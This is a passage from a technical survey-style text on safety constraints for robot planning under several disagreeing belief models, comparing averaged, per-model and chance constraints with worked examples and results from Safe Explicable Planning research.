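Economists had found a similar pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006) showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in Pareto-optimal allocations, only beliefs and discount factors determine which consumers survive in the long run. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a simple case in which traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience bet on repeated events. Their shares of total wealth change exactly as the probabilities of their models would under Bayes' rule. The trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the wealth, even if those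 beliefs are wrong. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, later built a simple agent with shifting weights and studied its behaviour in a small environment.

### How the human's model loses its weight

A model can start with a large weight and soon have very little. Suppose the human's model in the box example starts at 0.5, while models 1 and 2 share the other half in their old ratio of 60 to 35. Before it places the box, the robot watches some deliveries arrive. Models 1 and 2 give each delivery a probability of 0.8 of being on time, and the human's model gives it 0.5. After n deliveries, all on time, the weight of the human's model is

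0.5ⁿ / (0.5ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ).

| Deliveries, all on time | Weight of the human's model | Average harm probability at A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0.307 |
| 4 | 13.2% | 0.091 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 0.065 |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.019 |

After the sixth delivery, the weight on the human's model is below the 6.2% needed to block A under a bound of 0.05. A late delivery would have raised that weight, because the human's model gives a late delivery a probability of 0.5 and the other models give it 0.2. One late delivery cancels the effect of about two on-time deliveries.

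Deliveries give no evidence about whether the cup is full, but the human's belief about the cup still loses weight because the robot judges the human's model as a whole by its forecasts. If the weights are meant as probabilities, the planner can avoid this by adding models that combine the human's belief about the cup with the others' belief about deliveries. Under the theorem, however, each weight belongs to a person, so someone who forecasts deliveries badly loses influence over everything the robot does.

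Critch and Russell's theorem concerns utilities and includes no safety bound. A planner who adds an averaged constraint has to decide which weights to use and when to apply it. If the planner recomputes the constraint with the updated weights, the robot may use A after six punctual deliveries. If the planner keeps the weight of 0.5 and applies it to the harm each model predicts from now on, the average at A stays at 0.307 and the robot can't use A, whatever it observes.

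The planner might also apply the bound once, at the start, to the policy as a whole. This also uses the starting weights, but it is the most permissive of these arrangements. Consider a robot that watches four deliveries, uses A if all four are on time, and otherwise uses C. In the human's model, the probability of four punctual deliveries is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The policy's harm probability there is 0.0625 × 0.60 + 0.9375 × 0.04 = 0.075, and its average over the three models is about 0.043, so the policy passes. A constraint recomputed after four punctual deliveries would still block A, because A's average harm probability would then be 0.091. The bound on the whole policy allows the risk at A because the robot would probably have gone to C. Whether fixing a model's starting weight protects it therefore depends on which of these constraints the planner applies.

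### Should the bound bind in a model with little weight?

If the weights are sound probabilities, there is a good case for overriding the human's model. In the original example, the average of 0.043 at A is then the chance of an accident given all the robot's information, including the person's warning, weighted by the evidence for it. That chance is below the 0.05 the operator allowed.

Theory also supports averaging beliefs. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) start from a mild condition: if everyone agrees on the probabilities of two options' outcomes and is indifferent between the options, society should be indifferent too. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of theirs. The condition doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions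 it even allows a dictator. They say that a majority should not disregard minority opinions, but a weight of 0.05 can formally satisfy that and still leave A open.

The case for overriding also assumes that the weight reflects what the human knows. Suppose the person saw a colleague fill the cup while the robot was in another room. If the modellers set the weight at 0.05 without asking the person, they left out the most relevant evidence. Critch lists this among the limits of the theorem. If one party has observations that the other lacks, the other has reason to learn from them, perhaps even to give up some control of the machine in exchange, before anyone treats the disagreement as final.

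Requiring the bound to hold in every model would protect the human's model whatever its weight, but it would do the same for any other model. Suppose a visitor insists that the floor will collapse wherever the robot puts the box, and the planner adds this as a fourth model with a weight of 0.001 and a harm probability of 1 at every location. Under this rule, the robot can no longer put the box anywhere. The averaged constraint hardly changes, since the average at C rises only from 0.0115 to about 0.0125.

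Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, defend something close to a veto and try to keep out far-fetched models. In their example, two economists bet $100 on what is inside a pillow. Each is 90% sure of winning, they have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner pays $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35. But under any single belief applied to both of them, the bet only moves money from one to the other and destroys a good pillow, so together they lose $50. Brunnermeier and colleagues call a choice efficient or inefficient only if that verdict holds under every reasonable belief. By this they mostly mean the beliefs of the people involved and all weighted averages of them, so a claim that none of these people believes cannot block a verdict.

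However, the criterion gives no verdict on many choices. Suppose one economist is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. Cutting it open is then good under one belief and bad under the other, so the criterion gives no verdict. The same would be true of location A, which meets the bound in models 1 and 2 but breaks it in the human's. Under a safety rule, the lack of a verdict is usually a reason not to act, but leaving a poisonous pillow in use is also dangerous. The criterion doesn't exclude the visitor either, because someone in the room does believe that the floor will collapse, so the planner still has to decide whose beliefs are reasonable.

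#### When the weight measures standing

The argument for overriding fails if the weight measures influence. Suppose the human's model has a weight of 0.05 because the human is a junior employee. The weight then reflects how far the firm will go to please this person and is not evidence about whether the cup is full. An averaged constraint would still discount the risk at A because of that person's rank.

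Critch's discussion of bargaining gives a reason to offer a person with a low weight a separate guarantee. Each party to a negotiation has a fallback, the result they expect if there is no agreement. A policy that maximises a weighted sum can leave someone worse off than their fallback, and that person would do better to refuse. An employee who can refuse to work beside the robot therefore has grounds to insist that the bound hold in their own model before they agree to do so, whatever their weight in the rest of the agreement.

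One objection to such guarantees is that they reward exaggeration. Critch notes that parties may gain by overstating their fallbacks or misreporting their beliefs. If a reported harm probability above 0.05 is enough to close a location, someone who just dislikes having boxes at A can report a probability that high. The firm could reasonably ask what the person saw before accepting the figure, although asking for evidence is different from giving a report less weight because of the person's rank.

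#### Whether the human agreed to it

A defender of shifting weights could answer that the human accepted them in advance. In the delivery example, the human thought a run of six punctual deliveries had only a 1 in 64 chance of happening, and might well have traded influence in that case for more influence in others. By Critch and Russell's theorem, principals with different beliefs who refuse all such trades miss something both would prefer.

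Gilboa and colleagues give the best published reply, though it concerns agreements in general and does not mention safety bounds. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. They agree only because they hold incompatible beliefs about who will win. The duel's total value is −4 whatever single probability an observer gives to the first man's victory. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the agreement does not justify the duel, but not that society must forbid it. Philippe Mongin calls such agreement spurious, and his *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) extends the criticism to cases without uncertainty.

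The cake example has the same structure. Halving the cake gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, while their bet gives a total of 30 whatever the colour. Each accepts the loss because they expect the other to bear it. A bet over cake does little harm, but a person who trades away protection from electric shock in the same way may be the one who gets hurt.

People who are less certain may not want to make such a bet. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reports a result from earlier work on people who each hold a range of beliefs and judge each option by its worst case. They can reach a Pareto-optimal arrangement without betting if and only if at least one belief is plausible to all of them. If Alice thought the chance of a red cake was anywhere from 40% to 90%, the bet would be worth only 0.4 × 30 = 12 to her in the worst case, and she would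 rather have half the cake.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) applies the idea of spurious agreement to doubts. In one example, a reform is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob in one state of the world and −70 in the other, so it beats the status quo only if the good state has a probability above 0.7. Ann puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, yet a society that adopted Ann's most hopeful figure, 0.8, would say so. When people value the outcomes alike, Kurata and Nakamura require society to respect a doubt that everyone shares. They prove that, for every combination of one belief from each person, society's set of beliefs must then include some weighted average of those beliefs. The rule covers only shared doubts, so if Ann were sure that the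 reform was good, it would not require society to respect Bob's doubt.

#### What counts as harm

Sometimes people agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is harm. Suppose the person beside the robot counts soaked patient records as an accident and the engineers count only injuries. Watching more deliveries can't show who is right. Yet under the theorem the person's definition would lose weight along with their forecasts, because the invented coin ties each person's view of the facts to their view of what matters. Critch says that many people think it is a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way.

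The person has a strong claim here, since they know more about what would harm them than any sensor can detect. But someone who counts every inconvenience as harm could stop all the robot's work. Weights are a poor tool for settling this, because a low weight keeps the disputed harm in the calculation but reduces its influence by an amount that nobody has justified. It would be more direct for the operator to decide, before weighting any models, which outcomes the bound covers.

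### When the human is wrong

The human may also be mistaken about the facts. If the cup is empty, keeping the box away from A reduces the robot's return by at least 2 units and protects nobody. The robot can then try to correct the human's model through explanation instead of obeying or overriding it.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as a search for corrections to the human's model. Their example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Someone directing the robot may think this is pointless and leave it out, and the robot may fall over. The search changes one fact at a time in the human's model to match the robot's, until the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected model. The explanation is the smallest set of changes that does this. For the Fetch robot, it is the single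 fact that the arm must be tucked in before a move. The method assumes that the robot knows the human's model and that the human can plan as well as the robot can.

Giving every model a veto would do no harm in this case. The plan without tucking fails in the robot's model, and the plan with tucking only looks wasteful to the human. A mistaken human with a veto can block a safe plan but can't make the robot follow an unsafe one.

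Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, describe a situation where a veto would rule out a robot's best route. The robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The commander believes that fire blocks a corridor the robot knows is clear, so the best route looks unsafe to the commander. The robot can keep to that route and explain it by sending two corrections to the map. It can also use a passage that both consider passable, but it must first do the extra work of clearing away rubble. The planner can combine the two approaches because it treats each explanation as an action within the plan.

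For the box, a safety explanation would need to achieve less than the search by Chakraborti and colleagues does. It would only have to lower the person's estimate of the probability of harm at A to 0.05 or less, not convince them that A is the best location. If the robot shows the person that the cup is empty, and their estimate for A falls from 0.60 to 0.02, then A meets the bound in all three models without anyone being overridden.

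This works only if the robot is right, since every correction in the search comes from the robot's own model. If the cup is full and the sensors missed the water, a persuasive explanation leads the human to give up a correct belief. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a person who rejects an explanation and argues for changing the robot's model instead. The robot needs that correction in the running example, because only the human knows about the water.

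## A separate bound for every model

To stop a low weight from removing a model's protection, an operator can leave the weights out of the safety rule. The per-model constraint requires the harm probability to stay within the bound in each candidate model separately:

h₁ ≤ d, h₂ ≤ d, …, hₙ ≤ d.

The planner can still use weights to choose among the policies that pass, but no choice of weights makes a breach acceptable.

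In the box example, location A fails because its harm probability is 0.60 in the human's model, and B fails because its harm probability is 0.08 in model 2. Only C stays within 0.05 in all three models. The robot therefore earns 6 instead of the 10 it could earn under the averaged constraint.

### Choosing a location at random

The robot can do better than 6 if it may choose at random. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of using A, B and C. In each model, the harm probability of this mixed policy is the average of the three locations' harm probabilities, with a, b and c as the weights. Finding the best mixture is then a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers:

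maximise 10a + 8b + 6c, subject to

- 0.01a + 0.01b + 0.01c ≤ 0.05 (model 1)
- 0.02a + 0.08b + 0.01c ≤ 0.05 (model 2)
- 0.60a + 0.03b + 0.04c ≤ 0.05 (the human's model)
- a + b + c = 1, with none of them negative.

The best mixture uses A about 2.8% of the time, B about 56.7% and C the remaining 40.5%, for a return of about 7.25. Its harm probability is exactly 0.05 in model 2 and in the human's model, and 0.01 in model 1. The mixture works because C's harm probability is well below the bound in model 2, which leaves room for B. In the human's model, B and C are both slightly below the bound, which leaves room for a little of A.

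Mixing can also satisfy the bounds when no single choice does. If the operator lowered the bound to 0.037, C would fail too, since its harm probability is 0.04 in the human's model. A robot that used B 37.5% of the time and C otherwise would still pass, with a harm probability of 0.03625 in both model 2 and the human's model.

The linear programme also gives a shadow price for each bound, the rate at which the best return rises as that bound loosens. Loosening the bound from 0.05 to 0.06 in model 2 alone raises the best return by about 0.30. The same change in the human's model alone adds about 0.07, and in model 1 it adds nothing, because the policy is already far below the bound there. An operator who wants a little more return should look first at model 2, perhaps by having someone tighten the stand at B.

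That comparison holds only for small changes to the bounds. If the operator deleted the human's bound, the robot could always use A and earn 10, a gain of 2.75. Deleting model 2's bound would raise the return only to about 8.07. Each unit of loosening adds less return for the human's bound than for model 2's, but A breaks the human's bound by so much that deleting it adds more in total.

The shadow prices also work like the weights in a weighted sum. They are 29.5 per unit of harm probability in model 2 and 6.6 per unit in the human's model. If we multiply each location's harm probabilities by these prices and subtract both results from its return, all three locations score about 5.44. As in Grand-Clément's example with two orders of action, the score alone gives no reason to prefer the safe mixture to always using A.

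### What a mixed policy promises on one run

The mixed policy meets the bound before the robot draws a location, but the location it draws may not. On about one run in 36 the robot draws A, which has a 0.60 chance of an accident in the human's model. On most other runs it draws B, which has a 0.08 chance of harm in model 2. Overall, the robot draws a location that breaks the bound in one of the models on about three runs in five.

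Good draws can still make up for bad ones, much as good models could under the averaged constraint, but the robot sets the probabilities of the draw and so knows them exactly, while the weights on the models may be wrong. If the human's model is correct, accidents will happen on about 5% of runs over the long term, however little weight anyone gave that model.

The long-term figure assumes a new draw for every box. If a company instead drew once for all its robots for a year, there would be a 2.8% chance that every robot used A all year. An operator who needs the bound to hold even after the draw has to use C.

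### Random choice and learning in longer tasks

In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2014) study per-model requirements for tasks with many steps. They call the candidate models environments and look for one policy that reaches a target with at least a required probability in each. This probability may differ between environments. Their example is a treatment guideline for two patient populations that doctors cannot tell apart. A minimum probability of success is equivalent to a maximum probability of failure, so this is the per-model constraint in another form.

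Random choice is sometimes necessary. In one example, an agent has two actions and can reach the target with probability 0.5 in both environments only by randomising between the actions. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that policies without randomness are enough when the requirement is to succeed in every environment with certainty or with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For lower required probabilities, randomness may be needed. An operator who tolerates no harm in any model therefore loses nothing by ruling out random choice, but an operator with a bound of 0.05 may lose a good deal.

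A policy with memory can also learn which model it is in. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a 52-card deck that is missing one card. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before making one guess at the missing card. There are 52 models, one for each possible missing card. A player who keeps looking until 51 different cards have appeared will guess correctly with probability 1 in every model.

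If someone has instead added a duplicate of one card, no single observation can show which card it is. The player can look many times and then name the card that appeared most often. More looking brings the probability of a correct guess closer to 1 in every environment, but it never reaches 1. With such a policy, a planner can meet strict bounds in models that call for opposite actions. Looking has no penalty in the card game, but a robot that had to lean on the stand at B to find out whether it was loose would run a risk in model 2 while learning.

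Planning can still be hard when each environment has its own requirement. Raskin and Sankur prove that meeting given probabilities is NP-hard with just two environments, even if the agent never returns to a state it has left. For a fixed number of environments, Chatterjee and colleagues can decide in polynomial time whether near-certain success is possible in all of them. For intermediate probabilities, they give a method that approximates the best guarantee, but the memory it needs can grow doubly exponentially.

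### Why the usual linear programme breaks down

The difficulty shows up clearly in the standard method for constrained problems. In a single model, planners often solve a constrained MDP with a linear programme whose unknowns are visit frequencies. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less. The frequencies have to balance. The visits to each state s′ must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else:

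Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Both return and cost are then sums of visit frequencies multiplied by fixed numbers, so a safety bound adds one line to the programme. To recover the policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the total visits to s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

If several models share the same transition probabilities and differ only in their costs, one set of frequencies applies to all of them and each bound is again one extra line. When the transition probabilities differ, the same policy produces different frequencies in each model. In Steimle's junction example from earlier, an agent that starts with action 1 reaches the junction with probability 0.1 in one model and 0.9 in the other.

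A planner could give each model its own frequencies and its own balance equations. But the programme might then send the agent out by the correct exit in both models, as if it knew which model was true, although the correct exits differ. To rule this out, the planner has to require the same action probabilities in each state. For two models with frequencies x₁ and x₂, and with x₁(s) and x₂(s) for the total visits to s, the condition is

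x₁(s, a) · x₂(s) = x₂(s, a) · x₁(s).

This multiplies unknowns together, so the programme is no longer linear. Hanni and colleagues say this mismatch is why standard methods for constrained MDPs do not apply to planning with a robot's model and a human's model.

The approach used for the box, with one unknown for each fixed policy, stays linear whatever the transition probabilities are. But it soon becomes impractical because the number of policies grows so fast. Four actions in each of 16 states give 4¹⁶ fixed policies, over four billion.

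### One extra line per model in a mixed-integer programme

Planners can keep the programme linear by giving up random choice. In the formulation that Steimle uses for tasks of fixed length, a variable π(t, s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s at time t, and 0 otherwise. All the models share these variables. Each model m also has its own value v(m, t, s), the return still to come from state s at time t. For every model, time, state and action, the programme requires

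v(m, t, s) ≤ r(m, s, a) + Σ P(m, s′ | s, a) · v(m, t + 1, s′) + M · (1 − π(t, s, a)),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and M is a very large number. If the policy takes action a, the last term is zero and the value cannot exceed what that action really yields in model m. If the policy takes some other action, M makes the right-hand side so large that the line has no effect.

Steimle's programme maximises a weighted return and has no safety bound, but one is easy to add. To guarantee a return of at least f in model m, the planner adds a constraint requiring the average of v(m, 1, s) over the starting states to be at least f. Because v can never exceed the policy's true return, any solution that satisfies this constraint has a true return of at least f in that model. If the bound applies to a separate cost, each model also needs a second set of values for that cost, with the inequality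 reversed so that these values are never below the true cost. One constraint per model then caps the expected cost at d.

*Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also adds constraints to a multi-model programme, but these are capacity limits, such as how often a health service can choose a particular treatment. It uses chronic care delivery as its example and includes a faster approximate algorithm because the exact programme is hard to solve.

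Steimle's tests show how hard the problem is to solve. The test set had 480 versions of a machine maintenance problem, none with a safety bound, and each method had 300 seconds per version. A commercial solver using the mixed-integer programme finished 50 of them, while a branch-and-bound method designed for the problem finished 409. Of the 120 smallest versions, with four states, four actions and four decision times, the solver finished 9 and the branch-and-bound method finished all 120. The solver succeeded only where the policy from the blended model was already within 1% of the best possible, which left little to improve.

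The large number M is probably the cause. A solver begins by letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. If it sets π to one half, the last term is half of M, which is still so large that the constraint restricts nothing. The solver therefore starts with an estimate that is far too optimistic and improves it slowly.

Branch and bound avoids M, and it could handle per-model bounds too. If the actions fixed so far keep the best achievable return in even one model below the required level, no completion of the policy can be safe, and the planner can drop the branch. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the numbers of states and decision times but only in proportion to the number of models, so adding another person's model increases it much less than adding another state.

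Both methods return a fixed policy. For the box, they would choose C with a return of 6 and miss the mixture worth 7.25.

### Safe Explicable Planning

Hanni and colleagues' Safe Explicable Planning, introduced earlier, is a per-model constraint for two models with different roles. Write V_H(π, s) for the return of policy π from state s in the human's model, V_R(π, s) for its return in the robot's own model, and V_R*(s) for the best return possible there. The planner maximises V_H(π, s) subject to

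V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R*(s) for every state s,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. The policies considered are all fixed rules that take one action in each state, so the doubts about random draws do not arise.

The bound covers every state because a run might begin in any of them. This also keeps the requirement in force partway through a run, which a bound on the starting state alone would not ensure. The objective covers every state too, and one policy may fit the human's expectations better from one state while another fits them better from a different state. The solution is therefore a Pareto set, which contains every safe policy for which no other safe policy does at least as well from all states in the human's model and better from at least one.

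#### Discarding actions

The planner first shrinks the list of policies. For each state and action, it uses the agent's model to compute the return from taking that action once and then following the best policy. If that return is less than δ times the best return from that state, the planner discards the action there.

Discarding an action this way never rules out a safe policy. After taking that action, a policy can do no better than the best policy does, so its return from that state is below the bound. Unsafe policies can still remain, because small losses add up. Suppose the best return is 100 and δ is 0.9, so the bound is 90. If each of two detours lowers the return by 6, each passes the test on its own, but a policy that takes both returns 88. The search therefore still has to check complete policies.

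An earlier method by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib used the stricter threshold 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ), which is 0.99 when γ and δ are both 0.9. This threshold was meant to give the agent a worst-case guarantee, but it can rule out policies that meet the bound.

#### The exact search

The exact method, called policy descent tree search, starts from the best policy in the agent's model. It changes the action in one state at a time, and only to an action that is no better in the agent's model, so the return from every state stays the same or falls. Once a policy breaks the bound, every policy further down that branch breaks it too, so the search abandons the branch. Among the safe policies it finds, it keeps those that no other beats in the human's model.

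The search is exact only if it can reach every safe policy without passing through an unsafe one. If a safe policy differs from the agent's best policy, then in at least one state where they differ, switching to the best policy's action does not lower the return, because otherwise the safe policy would beat the best one. The resulting policy is at least as good from every state, so it is also safe. Repeating the switch leads to the best policy through safe policies only, and the tree search can follow that path in reverse.

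#### The greedy search

Policy ascent greedy search looks for only one policy in the Pareto set. It also starts from the agent's best policy, but it tries changes that are at least as good in the human's model. It keeps each change that leaves the bound satisfied from every state and stops when no further change is possible.

Hanni and colleagues state that the result always belongs to the Pareto set. They argue that if a better safe policy existed, some single change would improve the current one. They do not show that this change would itself be safe, and the example of the two detours shows that it may not be. Suppose the first detour is worth 1 in the human's model and the second is worth 5. A greedy search that tries the first detour first will adopt it. Adding the second would then break the bound, and dropping the first would lower the return in the human's model, so the search stops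 with a gain of 1. A policy that takes only the second detour is safe, gains 5, and is better from both decision points. The greedy result is safe in the agent's model, but it need not be the most explicable policy available.

For large problems, Hanni and colleagues group similar states into clusters and require the same action in every state of a cluster, which leaves far fewer policies. The guarantees still hold if the states in each cluster do call for the same action. It is still an open question how much goes wrong when this is only approximately true.

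### Cliffs, a wumpus and a napkin

Hanni and colleagues tested the methods in two simulated settings. In the cliff worlds, the agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. In its own model it never slips, so the best route runs along the edge. The human believes the agent may slip, especially on the rougher ground near the drop, and expects it to stay as far from the edge as possible. The small version has 16 non-terminal states, and the large one has 301, which the researchers grouped into 10 clusters.

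The wumpus world is a cave on a five-by-five grid, containing two gold coins and a monster, the wumpus, that moves towards the agent. The agent's reward is 30 for each coin, 100 for leaving the cave and −100 for meeting the wumpus. In the agent's model its moves always succeed, but the human thinks they sometimes fail, so to the human, going near the wumpus is risky. This world has 2,116 non-terminal states in 15 clusters.

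The table gives results for both searches after discarding actions. Times are in minutes on a laptop.

| World | δ | Policies checked, exact search | Minutes | Size of Pareto set | Policies checked, greedy search | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,677 | 18.2 | 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
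| Large cliff | 0.90 | 2,060 | 25.0 | 2 | 27 | 0.4 |
| Wumpus | 0.95 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Wumpus | 0.90 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 | 5 | 0.2 |

The exact search took an hour and a half on a world with 16 states, while the greedy search took less than a second. Loosening the bound made the exact search much slower in the small cliff world and the wumpus world, because more policies were safe and it had to check them all. Discarding actions helped most in the wumpus world. At a δ of 0.90, the exact search without that step checked about 24,000 policies there and took 359 minutes. In the small cliff world at the same δ, discarding actions cut the time only from 102 minutes to 90.

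The resulting behaviour fell between the policies that were best under each of the two models. In the cliff worlds, the agent moved away from the edge, though less far than the human expected. In the wumpus world, the agent's best policy collected both coins while staying close to the wumpus, whereas the human expected it to collect only one. At a δ of 0.90, the researchers picked from the 197 policies one that collected both coins by a longer route and stayed farther from the wumpus. They chose it for its average distance from the wumpus, a criterion that is not part of the planning problem.

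In a trial, a physical MOVO robot helped set a dining table. The user expected it to put a napkin beside the plate, but a vase of water stood in the way of its arm. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, away from the user. With δ at 0.85, it drove its base round to the user's side and put the napkin by the plate. Lowering δ to 0.80 allowed a plan that was worse for the robot, in which it moved the vase before delivering the napkin. The trial shows that the method can run on a real robot. But because the researchers wrote the user's beliefs into the model themselves, it gives little evidence of how well the method would match a user's expectations when those beliefs have to be estimated.

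### Learning a policy when the human's model is unknown

These searches need both models in full and go through policies one at a time, which is infeasible when states and actions are continuous. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) moves the problem to reinforcement learning. Its opening example is a self-driving car joining a motorway. The passenger wants to merge as fast as possible and the car's own objective is to save energy, but to be safe the car must keep a minimum distance from the cars in front and behind.

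The method replaces the human's model with a learned reward that scores how expected the agent's behaviour looks. In earlier work on explicable policy search, people saw pairs of the agent's trajectories and said which one they expected. The method seeks a policy that maximises the learned reward while keeping the agent's return on its own task at or above d₀ and each safety cost below its own threshold.

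Everything in this formulation, including the learned reward, applies to behaviour in the agent's own model. The problem has only one set of transition probabilities and one set of visit frequencies, so it is an ordinary constrained MDP. Safety has its own cost, separate from the return. Each threshold limits a quantity the designer can interpret, so the thresholds are easier to set than the single factor that earlier methods used to add explicability to reward.

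To solve the problem, the researchers use constrained policy optimization, which improves the policy in small steps. Each step uses linear approximations of the objective and the limits near the current policy, and is the best step that satisfies the approximated limits. If an approximation error has pushed the policy over a limit, the next step reduces the violation instead. This is meant to keep the agent safe while still learning. The existing version handled one limit, and the researchers derived a formula for two, one on the task and one on safety. The formula covers four cases, in which the step is restricted by both limits, only the task limit, only the safety limit, or neither.

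The experiments tested the method in two simulated tasks, with three training runs each. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting vases or entering hazardous areas. The simulated user worried about the vases but did not know about the hazards. An agent that maximised only the user's expectations drove through the hazards, and so did one that maximised a weighted sum of expectations and task reward. The weighted version had the highest safety cost, partly because it sometimes wandered without reaching the goal. The new method avoided the hazards, kept further from the vases than the agent's own best policy did, and got almost as much task reward. Neither unsafe agent had a safety limit, so this comparison mainly confirms that a limit is necessary.

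The second task is a fairer test because all the methods had a limit on safety costs. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and the user expected it to press two buttons on the way for a small extra reward. In an example run, the agent that followed the user's expectations pressed both buttons, and the one that followed its own objective pressed neither. The agents using the new method and the weighted sum each pressed one, but the weighted-sum agent took a longer route because nothing set a minimum for its task return. The new method stayed close to the agent's own best policy in both task reward and safety cost.

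In a physical trial, a UR5 robot arm had to place a cup near a user with a full glass in the way. The weighted method picked up the glass, moved it across the table, then delivered the cup. The new method nudged the glass aside and delivered the cup with fewer movements. In all these tests the researchers assumed that the learned reward was already available, so they did not test how errors in learning it would affect the policy.

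The learned reward makes the problem easier, but it records only which behaviour the person expects and omits what the person thinks would happen. A planner with only this reward cannot calculate the chance of an accident in the human's model, so it cannot bound that chance as a per-model constraint requires.

### Where these methods leave the human unprotected

Safe Explicable Planning has the human's full model, but it sets no bound in that model either. In the cliff worlds, the human believes that the agent could fall. The agent's model contains no such risk for a walker on the edge, so δ mostly limits how long a detour the agent may take. If the human were right about the slippery ground, the safety bound would increase the risk of a fall by ruling out routes that stayed too far from the drop.

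The exact search could enforce a second bound. It already visits every policy that is safe in the agent's model, so the planner could compute each policy's probability of harm in the human's model and discard any policy whose probability exceeds d before comparing the rest. The greedy search would be harder to adapt, because its starting policy might already break the new bound.

Treating a low return as a sign of danger also makes the permitted risk grow with the reward for reaching the goal. In one of the small cliff worlds, the best return is 94 and a fall carries a penalty of 100, so falling instead of reaching the goal lowers the return by about 194. With δ at 0.90, the agent may give up 9.4. If its model did include a risk of falling, it could accept a chance of up to about 5%. If the reward for reaching the goal rose by 100, the same δ would permit a chance of about 6.6%, although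 the cliff would be no less dangerous. A separate limit on harm, like the one in the learning version, does not depend on the size of the reward.

Choosing δ is also difficult. Hanni and colleagues suggest estimating it from the task. In the cliff world, the longest sensible detour returns 90, so they propose 90/94, or about 0.957. That works when the designer already knows which policies are safe and what they return. Using a fraction also requires positive returns. If the best possible return from some state is −100, a δ of 0.9 sets the threshold at −90, and even the best policy fails the test.

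Finally, the planner must know both models, and they must share states and actions. Experts might specify the human's model, or the robot might learn it from feedback. If that model is wrong, the robot may surprise the person, but the bound in the robot's own model still holds. An error in the robot's model is more serious, because the only bound applies to that model. In the running example, the robot does not know about the water, so location A would count as safe in its own model. Even if the planner added a bound for the human's model, that model could use only the shared states. Unless those states record whether the cup is full, the human's model can mark A as dangerous but cannot make the danger depend on the cup, so A would stay off limits even after the cup was emptied.

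## Capping the total weight of the models in breach

A separate bound for every model gives each model a veto, including the model of the visitor who insists that the floor will collapse. An operator can remove the veto and keep much of the protection by letting a policy break the bound in some models, provided that those models carry little weight in total. This is a chance constraint over models:

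total weight of the models j in which hⱼ > d must be at most ε.

Suppose the visitor's model has a weight of 0.001 and the cap, ε, is 0.01. Every location breaks the bound in the visitor's model, but C breaks it in no other model, so the robot can use C. Location A still fails because it also breaks the bound in the human's model, which has a weight of about 0.05, and B fails because it breaks the bound in model 2, which has a weight of about 0.35. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) notes that earlier researchers proposed chance constraints on uncertain parameters because they found the usual worst-case approach too restrictive.

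With the visitor gone, the result depends on whether ε is below the human's weight. At an ε of 0.04, A fails and only C passes. All three models weigh more than 0.04, so every model must meet the bound. At an ε of 0.05, A passes and the robot earns 10. A would pass even if an accident there were certain in the human's model. The averaged constraint would reject A in that case, because the average would be 0.063. For a model that weighs no more than ε, the chance constraint can therefore offer less protection than the averaged constraint it was meant to improve on.

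A chance constraint does better than the averaged constraint against small breaches in models with a lot of weight. With a small ε, it rejects every policy that exceeds the bound in models with 99% of the weight, including slight breaches that the averaged constraint can admit. Location B fails the chance constraint at any ε below 0.35, although its harm probability in model 2 is only 0.03 above the bound.

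### Chance across models and chance within one

The term "chance constraint" often refers to randomness within a single model. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total discounted cost of a run to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ, where one set of transition probabilities generates all the runs. If an accident costs 1 and the budget is 0, this limits the harm probability in that model to δ. In the box example, d is already that limit. The new number, ε, limits the total weight of the models whose harm probability exceeds d.

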